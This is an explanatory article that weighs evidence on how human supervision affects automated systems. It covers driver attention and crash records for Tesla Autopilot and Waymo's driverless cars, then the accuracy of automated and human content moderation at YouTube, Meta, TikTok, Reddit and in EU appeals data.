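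Reminders seem to change where drivers look. In Victor's first experiment, 30 drivers got no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, a reminder appeared after a single glance away of more than 3.4 seconds, or if the driver had mostly been looking elsewhere for 12 seconds. None of the 16 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds. The researchers had also given these drivers fuller instructions, so the reminders may not explain the whole difference. A person in the back seat decided when to trigger the reminders, and a camera might do this less well.

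Over time, drivers adapt to the reminders. For a study published in 2024, the IIHS observed 14 people who used Autopilot for a month and together received nearly 4,000 reminders over about 12,000 miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and after the first week the number of reminders that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64%. But the drivers also became more willing to do other things between reminders. They had learned how to avoid stronger warnings without necessarily learning to supervise the car.

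The IIHS has also rated how well cars guard against this. In 2024, in its first ratings, it tested 14 partial automation systems. The criteria included whether a system monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, and how quickly its warnings escalated. The IIHS rated one system "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". A good score is not evidence of fewer crashes, because the ratings measure a car's safeguards.

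Many of the drivers who hit the obstacle in Sweden were looking straight at it, so even a perfect eye tracker would not have flagged them. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) instead tried to predict who would crash from the behaviour of 54 of Victor's drivers over the whole drive. Such an algorithm could warn a driver or restrict the automation before anything appears in the road, but it would need testing on drivers other than the ones used to develop it. Victor and colleagues favour either building automation that doesn't need the driver as a backup or making the driver share the driving throughout, so that it is always clear who has to brake.

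## Crash records of supervised and driverless cars

Experiments can show how a supervising driver fails, but not how often those failures end in crashes on public roads. In many recorded crashes of supervised Teslas, the driver had several seconds to react and did little or nothing, and insurance data show no clear safety benefit from partial automation. Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers in the same cities. The Tesla and Waymo records cover different machines on different roads, so they don't establish that a car is safer without a supervisor.

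### Crashes with Autopilot

Autopilot is Tesla's partial automation system. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating it in August 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. By June 2022 the regulator had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which injured 15 people and killed one, according to Fortune (2022). On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. Video showed that the emergency scenes had been visible for about eight seconds on average, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. In 11 crashes, the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the data indicated that the driver's hands were on the wheel. Many of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track also had their hands on the wheel.

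NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash fell outside the investigation for some other reason. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the case, sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---:|
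| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

The first group includes 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of the 211 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

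| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---:|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react, enough time for a car at 70 miles per hour to travel 156 metres. NHTSA had data on what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked only in the last second or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered only in the last second or not at all. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. The logs don't show whether the drivers weren't looking or were looking and expected the car to brake.

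In the third group of crashes, the driver didn't notice that Autopilot had handed back the steering. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but kept controlling the speed. A driver who thought the car was still steering would then let it drift out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver's input. Neither the driver's intervention nor the design of the controls would have caused the error alone.

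These figures are a poor guide to how many of Autopilot's errors drivers correct. A driver who sees a parked fire engine and brakes in time doesn't appear in a crash file, so NHTSA's sample consists almost entirely of failed supervision. Investigators also knew that a crash had followed when they judged what an attentive driver would have seen. Hindsight could have affected their judgment of a hazard visible for three seconds, but probably not of one visible for ten.

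### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and fixed nearly all of them with a software update. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati, the update added warnings and further checks on drivers, including when they used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

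NHTSA also called Tesla an outlier because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it. Other makers' systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control.

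In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a follow-up, RQ24009, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Crash counts alone are a poor way to answer this, because Tesla largely receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to US police. Tesla's published crash rates typically count the same kind of crash, so comparing them with a rate for all police-reported crashes makes Autopilot look much safer than it is.

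### Insurance claims

Insurance data include cars that didn't crash, so they avoid the problem of studying only failures. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of the IIHS, compared claims for cars of the same models with different features. The table shows the change in claims for damage to other people's property, as reported by Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* and eDriving.

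| Features | Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | BMW and Mini, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | −8% | −13% |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | No additional benefit | −25% |
| The same, with partial automation | No additional benefit | No significant additional benefit |

An earlier HLDI bulletin interpreted the Nissan data more favourably. It concluded that early evidence showed the partial automation system was preventing crashes, perhaps because drivers who had it used cruise control more. Nissan sold several features together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

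The IIHS acknowledges that the claims don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was using. Partial automation is mainly for fast roads, so a benefit there could be hidden by thousands of claims for bumps in car parks. Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same cars. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) examines rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, where drivers are meant to use the systems, and crashes on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. A reduction on both kinds of road would suggest that something other than the automation was responsible, such as the type of person who buys the better-equipped car. Cicchino found no clear evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

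The absence of a clear benefit isn't evidence of harm, and these were fairly old systems. Still, the result is disappointing for systems that steer and brake smoothly under a person's supervision. With emergency braking, the person drives and the system brakes only when a crash is close, so the system is in effect the reviewer. According to Edmunds, such features are unobtrusive enough that most drivers leave them on. Boredom doesn't affect the emergency system, and drivers using it have less reason to stop watching the road.

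### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), covers 127 million miles up to September 2025.

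The human benchmark is the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in the same counties, divided by the miles people drove there. When two human-driven cars collide, both count, to match the way Waymo's total rises by one when a Waymo collides with a person's car. The benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too little on them for a comparison.

Crash rates also differ between districts of a city. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with 5.2, the average people would have with the same split of miles. If the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, the reduction is 33% without the adjustment and 62% with it.

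Scanlon and colleagues also adjusted for the hour and the day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo as for human drivers. Matching both place and time raised the benchmark by 41% to 71%, depending on the kind of crash.

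| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with people | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any injury | −82% | −88% to −77% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% | −93% to −80% |
| A serious or fatal injury | −90% | −100% to −78% |

Without the adjustment for place and time, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 70% to 75%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Whether adjusting for time is fair depends on the question being asked, because part of the extra risk at 2 a.m. comes from drunk drivers. They endanger any robotaxi nearby, but they also raise the benchmark crash rate above that of sober drivers at the same hour.

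### Which crashes remain

Waymo also publishes a running total with the adjustment for place but not for time. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. They had been in about 183 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,024 expected of human drivers, and in about three with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58. The main types of injury crash were:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
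|---|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, and Waymo's car is usually the one in front. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes in federal files from all driverless operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers the two counts are equal, since each rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio for driverless cars by causing more people to hit them from behind.

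### An independent count

The most useful check on Waymo's figures is an IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 736 crashes that operators of Level 4 cars had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Until June 2025, federal rules required reports of almost any contact, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers read each operator's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

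Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75% lower. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from Waymo's crash count, since the human rate is based on about 900,000 crashes. By chance alone, a count of 64 could easily have been 16 higher or lower. With smaller counts, the intervals become almost useless. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below to 269% above.

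Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. Abrupt braking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the pattern in Jang's data, at least for Waymo.

The independent result for injury crashes is close to Waymo's own, but the rates behind it are very different:

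| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All cities, Waymo's figures | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| All cities, IIHS | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| San Francisco, Waymo's figures | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| San Francisco, IIHS | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Phoenix, Waymo's figures | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Phoenix, IIHS | 0.25 | 1.33 | −81% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is five times the IIHS's. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it assumes that people never report 32% of injury crashes. The IIHS makes neither adjustment, and its human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. The two analyses also cover different years. The estimated benefit in a given city depends heavily on these choices, but in both cities Waymo's crash rate is far lower than the human rate by either method.

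The IIHS count also has a weakness, because it relies on accounts written by the companies. Jang had a language model classify similar accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Human readers might do better, but they have the same text. Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative because many of the crashes they included had no recorded police involvement. But their percentages imply that police had some involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's count is too low in the same proportion, its overall rate would still be about 64% below the human rate.

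### Empty cars and low standards

About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than human crashes do, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by a similar amount. That seems a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the benefit, but it doesn't give the injury rate for trips with a passenger.

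Another objection is that the average driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low a bar in a headline about the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Waymo says it compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulations, but such drivers' actual crash rate can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles they drive. A company deciding whether to put a careful supervisor in the car would want this stricter comparison with attentive, sober drivers.

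Fatal crashes are too rare to support a firm conclusion. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash involvement, so it means little that Waymo had none in that study.

### Supervised and driverless records side by side

The Autopilot investigation lacks a reliable crash rate, the insurance studies lack data on when the automation was on, and Waymo's analysis covers one company's fleet on selected city streets. Autopilot customers drive their own cars, often on fast roads, while Waymo maintains its fleet and chooses where it operates. Driverless operators learn about minor contacts from their cars' sensors, but Tesla may never learn of a customer's crash if the airbags don't deploy. Even if the rates were available, the difference between them would reflect all of these factors as well as the effect of supervision.

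A better test would compare the same software on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Waymo had 25 police-reportable crashes with a person supervising, but it publishes mileage only for its driverless operation. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than supervised test cars as a group, while driverless cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, crashed more often. The comparison used about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Companies tend to remove the safety driver once they think the software is ready, so the driverless miles may come from better software or easier routes.

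Some of Tesla's robotaxis have carried a safety monitor and others haven't, but crash counts in the federal files are not enough to compare the two groups. No national rule requires operators to report mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or none. Without separate mileage for monitored and unmonitored trips, a rise in crashes could be due to more driving. The monitored cars may also have used earlier software or operated in less familiar areas.

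Estimating the missing mileage can introduce large errors. To calculate a crash rate for all US driverless cars, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) scaled up Waymo's total of about 170 million miles. It used the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry's mileage, 49% and 68%. The first estimate alone implies about 350 million miles for the industry and the second about 250 million, so the choice between them changes the crash rate by nearly 40%.

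### What disengagements leave out

California requires companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, in which the safety driver takes over or the system switches itself off. The log may not show whether a takeover was necessary, so not every disengagement can be counted as an error that a person prevented. The count also leaves out every error the safety driver failed to notice.

Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles. The first tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they take over 50 times and prevent two crashes. The second tells its safety drivers to wait, and they take over ten times, also preventing two crashes but reacting too late to prevent a third. The second company reports a fifth as many disengagements, although its cars are no better and its safety drivers are worse at preventing crashes.

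Engineers can estimate what a takeover prevented by simulating what the car would have done without it. This method comes much closer to counting the errors that a reviewer removed, but engineers must assume how other road users would have reacted, and a small change in that assumption can turn a near miss into a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes collisions simulated this way from 6.1 million miles with trained operators. In the only one where the Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle, the other driver had cut in and immediately braked.

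### The people behind driverless cars

Waymo's crash rate also reflects the work of both machine and people, because its cars can request information from remote assistants. The company calls remote assistance part of the system's design and says an independent audit found that its programme follows industry best practice. The federal data barely record these assistants. Waymo enters "none" for the driver or operator in its driverless crashes, while Cruise entered "remote", a category that doesn't distinguish between advising a car and driving it. Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

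Comparing Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers therefore can't show how the cars would perform without their assistants. To estimate the assistants' contribution, researchers would also need to know when an assistant answered, what the answer was and what the car would otherwise have done.

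## Platform records of content moderation

YouTube's records from spring 2020 are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a platform loses many of its moderators. Removals nearly doubled, and so did the share of appeals that succeeded. Meta began a similar change in March 2026 with far better software, which it says makes fewer mistakes than people. Platforms supply most of these figures, and much of the outside evidence comes from appeals, which cover a tiny and unrepresentative share of decisions.

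### YouTube with fewer reviewers

In most cases, YouTube's software flags a video and a person decides whether to remove it. In March 2020, as Covid-19 emptied its offices, YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between removing only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would leave more rule-breaking videos up, and letting the software remove more, which would also take down some harmless videos. YouTube chose to remove more, knowing it would make these mistakes. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

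The table combines YouTube's percentages with the counts in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
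| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals increased, as the theory predicts. A reviewer who checks only flagged videos can only reduce the number of removals, so taking the reviewer away leads to more removals, some right and some wrong. YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software flagged. That is a lot of false positives, although software can be set to flag doubtful cases when a person will check them.

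This is a flawed experiment because YouTube had fewer reviewers and, at the same time, set its software to remove more in the most sensitive areas. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different videos. We therefore can't assume that reviewers would have prevented all the extra mistakes. According to YouGov's summary of a Financial Times report, YouTube later brought human moderators back because the software had removed too much.

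### From appeals to an error rate

Half of the appeals succeeded, but that doesn't mean half of the removals were wrong, because nobody appealed against 97% of them. Let *a* be the share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appeal, and suppose that YouTube decided every appeal correctly. The 161,000 reinstated videos are then *a* times the number of wrong removals, so for the second quarter

share of removals that were wrong = 1.4% ÷ *a*

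| Share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appeal (*a*) | Wrong removals, January to March | Wrong removals, April to June |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 14% |
| 5% | 14% | 28% |

Nobody outside YouTube knows *a*. If every owner of a wrongly removed video appealed, 1.4% of removals were wrong. At the other extreme, if those owners were no more likely to appeal than people whose videos broke the rules, about half were wrong. Reviewers normally clear millions of videos, which gives a rough hint of the true rate. If the software removed just two million such videos that spring, 18% of its removals were wrong, and about one in twelve owners of wrongly removed videos appealed successfully. The software may have removed far fewer, since YouTube presumably would not let it delete everything it used to pass to a person.

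The change between the two quarters is more informative than either quarter's level. If *a* stayed the same, the share of wrong removals doubled and their number nearly quadrupled. The real increase may have been larger, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos that software alone removed, so owners had less reason to appeal.

These figures exclude the rule-breaking videos that stayed up, of which there were probably fewer. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to leave up an extremist video than to delete a harmless one, and YouTube clearly thought it was much worse.

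### Language models at Meta

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would move to "AI-first enforcement" in stages, switching only where a new system had consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new systems use large language models. Meta also planned to rely less on outside firms such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand.

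Meta claimed that its systems caught more than twice as many adult sexual solicitation violations as people did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. It also said the systems covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its older systems had covered about 80 languages. By the summer, a Meta spokesman had given overall figures, saying the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*).

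These percentages are hard to interpret without the counts behind them. Suppose moderators find 1,000 violations in a test and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. Software that is better by Meta's percentages would find 1,100 violations and wrongly remove 87 posts, raising the share of correct removals from 91% to 93%. If the moderators had wrongly removed 500 harmless posts, the same percentages would mean a rise from 67% to 72%.

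Meta has not published how it judged mistakes, which posts it tested, how many there were, or the results by language, and any of these could change the conclusion. An average improvement of 13%, with over 60% in one category, is consistent with the software doing worse than people in other categories or languages. The result also depends on which people Meta compared it with, because a contractor with 20 seconds per post is easier to outperform than a specialist with time to look up a slang term. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers also decided what counted as a mistake, the test partly measured how well the software had learned to imitate them.

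Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how the software alone would compare with letting the software decide the easy posts and people decide the rest. That division of work did slightly better in the fact-checking experiment.

### Employees' accounts

People who work on moderation at Meta give a much less favourable account. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes Aisha Down's Guardian report of 25 November 2026, in which an employee described "skeleton teams" after cuts of up to two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports employees saying that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. Employees also said that getting a mistake corrected had become much harder, even for people who knew somebody at the company. Meta replied with the same two percentages and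 said that users can appeal. Meta also rejects similar internal criticism that Heise reports from the Financial Times, including a complaint that the company lacks adequate measures of the models' performance.

Employees can describe kinds of mistakes but cannot reliably estimate how common they are, because they hear only about the cases that reach them. Some have also just watched colleagues lose their jobs, which may bias their accounts. Some of the errors may come from overstretched human teams rather than software. But Meta's figures and the employees' accounts could both be right. Software can make fewer mistakes on average while making more in Amharic or Slovak, and a company can reduce mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to fix.

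One outside count gives the employees' claims some support. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But a monitoring group learns of more cases as more people hear of it, and its count doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken the rules or which system removed them. When the New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts in July, the company said its older tools had banned all five.

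### How much software decides

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to record each moderation action in a public database and publish regular reports. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission. Platforms' figures on automation, in these reports and elsewhere, still measure different things.

| Platform and period | What software did | Stated accuracy |
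|---|---|---|
| YouTube, April to June 2020, worldwide | First detected 95% of the removed videos | None, though half of appeals succeeded |
| Meta, October to December 2025, worldwide | Not stated | Less than 0.1% of all content wrongly removed |
| Meta, mid-2026, worldwide | About half of content review | 13% fewer mistakes than people |
| TikTok, July to December 2025, EU | Acted on 93.8% of rule-breaking content without human review | 97.6% of automated decisions confirmed as correct |

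YouTube's 95% figure, from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), measures detection by software, so it includes videos that a person then removed. TikTok's 93.8%, which Social Media Today reported, measures decisions made with no person involved.

According to heise, language models have replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. Most of Meta's removals were already automatic, so this half seems to refer to work that used to reach a person. Meta expects the models to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, which is a narrower claim than Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, might suggest. By all the figures, people now make a minority of the decisions. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October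 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

### What the accuracy figures mean

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, including the vast majority of posts that nobody considered removing. An error rate in the usual sense would be the share of removals that were wrong. If Meta removed 1% of all posts and a tenth of those removals were wrong, its figure would be 0.1%. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter on Facebook and Instagram. If they posted 200 billion, Meta could wrongly remove almost 200 million and still be below 0.1%.

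TikTok's 97.6% accuracy rate is more useful because it is a share of automated decisions. TikTok acted on about 112 million items in the EU in those six months. If 93.8% of them were automated and 2.4% of the automated decisions were wrong, the software made about 2.5 million mistakes. Six months earlier, TikTok (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. The fourfold increase suggests that TikTok counted different things in the two reports, so the fall in accuracy may not be real.

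The strength of TikTok's 97.6% figure as evidence also depends on how the company confirmed its decisions. The figure is good evidence if experienced moderators rechecked a random sample, but almost worthless if TikTok counted every removal that nobody successfully challenged as correct. By the second method, YouTube's accuracy would have been 98.6% in spring 2020, a quarter when the company said it was removing harmless videos. Neither method would count the rule-breaking posts that the software left up.

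The public database could in principle let outsiders check such claims. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the new reports from eight social media platforms with the 630 million actions they entered in the database for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days, and X typically entered its actions a month late. More seriously, earlier studies cited in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not describe the same actions as fully automated in the database. Until this conflict is resolved, even the share of decisions that involve a person is uncertain.

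### Reversals in Europe

The same law lets people in the EU take a dispute to an independent body. The largest published set of results, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), covers more than 24,000 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible. The centre's staff look at the content and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, but their decisions are not binding.

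The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases whose content it could review. In another 7,378 cases, it never received the content and ruled for the user by default. Including those cases would raise the reversal rate to 88%, but most of the reversals would then be default rulings made because platforms hadn't sent the content.

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
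|---|---:|---:|
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These cases are a very unrepresentative sample of the platforms' decisions. Somebody had to notice a decision, think it wrong, know that the centre existed and fill in a form. The centre reviewed fewer than 600 removals in a year, while platforms entered hundreds of millions of actions in the database. Spammers probably won't dispute the removal of their posts, and readers can't report hateful posts they never see.

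Campaign groups also submit cases in bulk. Three of them, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, all about content that platforms had left up. The centre agreed with them 68% of the time that the posts broke the rules. This is good evidence that platforms leave up a lot of hate speech, but it doesn't show what share of their decisions are wrong, because the groups choose posts that they believe break the rules. The centre agreed with the Slovak group 84% of the time, which fits the complaint that moderation is weaker in smaller languages, but the group may have chosen clearer cases.

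The platforms then make a further selection through the content they send. The centre may use the user's link to review content that a platform left up but doesn't send, but for removed posts and suspended accounts it depends on what the platform sends. More than 4,600 eligible disputes concerned suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The 35% is too low if Meta sent the cases it was surest of, but the bias could go either way if it sent whatever was easiest to find.

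Comparing rates within the centre's data is somewhat safer than using the overall rate. On restricted goods, such as drugs or weapons, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of 19 decisions to leave content up. On hate speech, it overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave content up. Platforms seem to remove content too readily for restricted goods and too reluctantly for hate speech, so making the software stricter or more lenient for both would make one of them worse.

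### Whose mistake a reversal corrects

A reversal shows that two judgements differed, and the centre's may be the wrong one. The centre doesn't separate first decisions by software from first decisions by people, and in some cases there may have been no first decision. It says most of the Slovak posts had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, told Courthouse News (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*) that many failures seem to come from weak attention to context, limited language expertise and users who deliberately evade filters, such as by replacing letters in a slur with symbols. People can miss context or lack language expertise as easily as machines. The three campaign groups' cases led to over 1,000 decisions, and the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

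Reddit has better records on this point, because some of its communities publish a log of every moderation action and who took it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million actions from 24 communities over the five years to November 2022. Bots took 44% of them. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions on the same comment.

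In 87% of disputed cases in these communities, a bot acted first and a person last. The person was nearly always restoring a comment the bot had removed. The paper also reports that only 46% of disputed cases involved a bot. The two figures are consistent only if the 46% counts actions rather than cases, which seems likely.

The machines were crude, though, and most seem to have been keyword filters like those participants wrote in the experiment on conditional delegation. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a ban on transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A language model would be very unlikely to make that mistake. The communities were also mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs. The researchers treated the last action as correct. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer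 on average, which weakly supports that assumption.

### Moderators and language models on the same posts

Researchers can test whether software judges posts as well as people do by giving both the same posts. They then have to decide how much agreement to expect, because moderators disagree with each other. If two moderators each judge 95% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of posts. A perfect model would agree with either moderator on 95% of posts and would appear to be wrong on the other 5%. Agreement between people is therefore a rough ceiling for the agreement to expect from a model. A model that reaches it might be as good as a moderator or better, but this test can't distinguish between the two.

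*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with human judges on posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' labels. Two of the researchers independently judged 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. The models judged the same posts by the same definition of rudeness. Any two of the three human judges (the two researchers and Bluesky's moderators) agreed on 83% to 92% of posts. The models agreed with the moderators on 84% to 91%, so on rudeness they agreed with the moderators about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

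The models did even better on posts where all three human judges agreed, with a sensitivity of 95% to 98% and a specificity of 91% to 96%. For intolerance and threats, specificity was higher, at 98% to 100%, but the models missed noticeably more of the posts that people had marked. The best of these models were among the leading ones in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The posts were short English texts with no pictures, links or replies, which makes the task easier than a moderator's. Rule-breaking posts were also far more common among them than in ordinary traffic. In a sample of 4.3 million posts, Bluesky had applied the three labels to 261. A model with a specificity of 99% would wrongly flag about 43,000 posts in that sample, and a person or another system would have to check them.

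The 261 labels greatly understate how much breaks the rules. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged Bluesky posts with their pictures. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They considered 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, along with 34.6% of similar posts that it had left alone and 2.7% of random ones. By their standard, about one moderated post in six was harmless, and many harmful posts had got through. Bluesky uses both people and software, so these are the errors of the two combined. Appeals from people whose posts were removed would reveal only the harmless posts removed by mistake, not the harmful ones that were missed.

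People and models agree much less often on harder cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes an experiment in which both chose between two posts containing slurs. Depending on the model, they made the same choice 68.5% to 80.8% of the time. When both posts used the same slur, agreement was 49% to 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only one person judged each pair, so the experiment can't show whether two people would have agreed more often.

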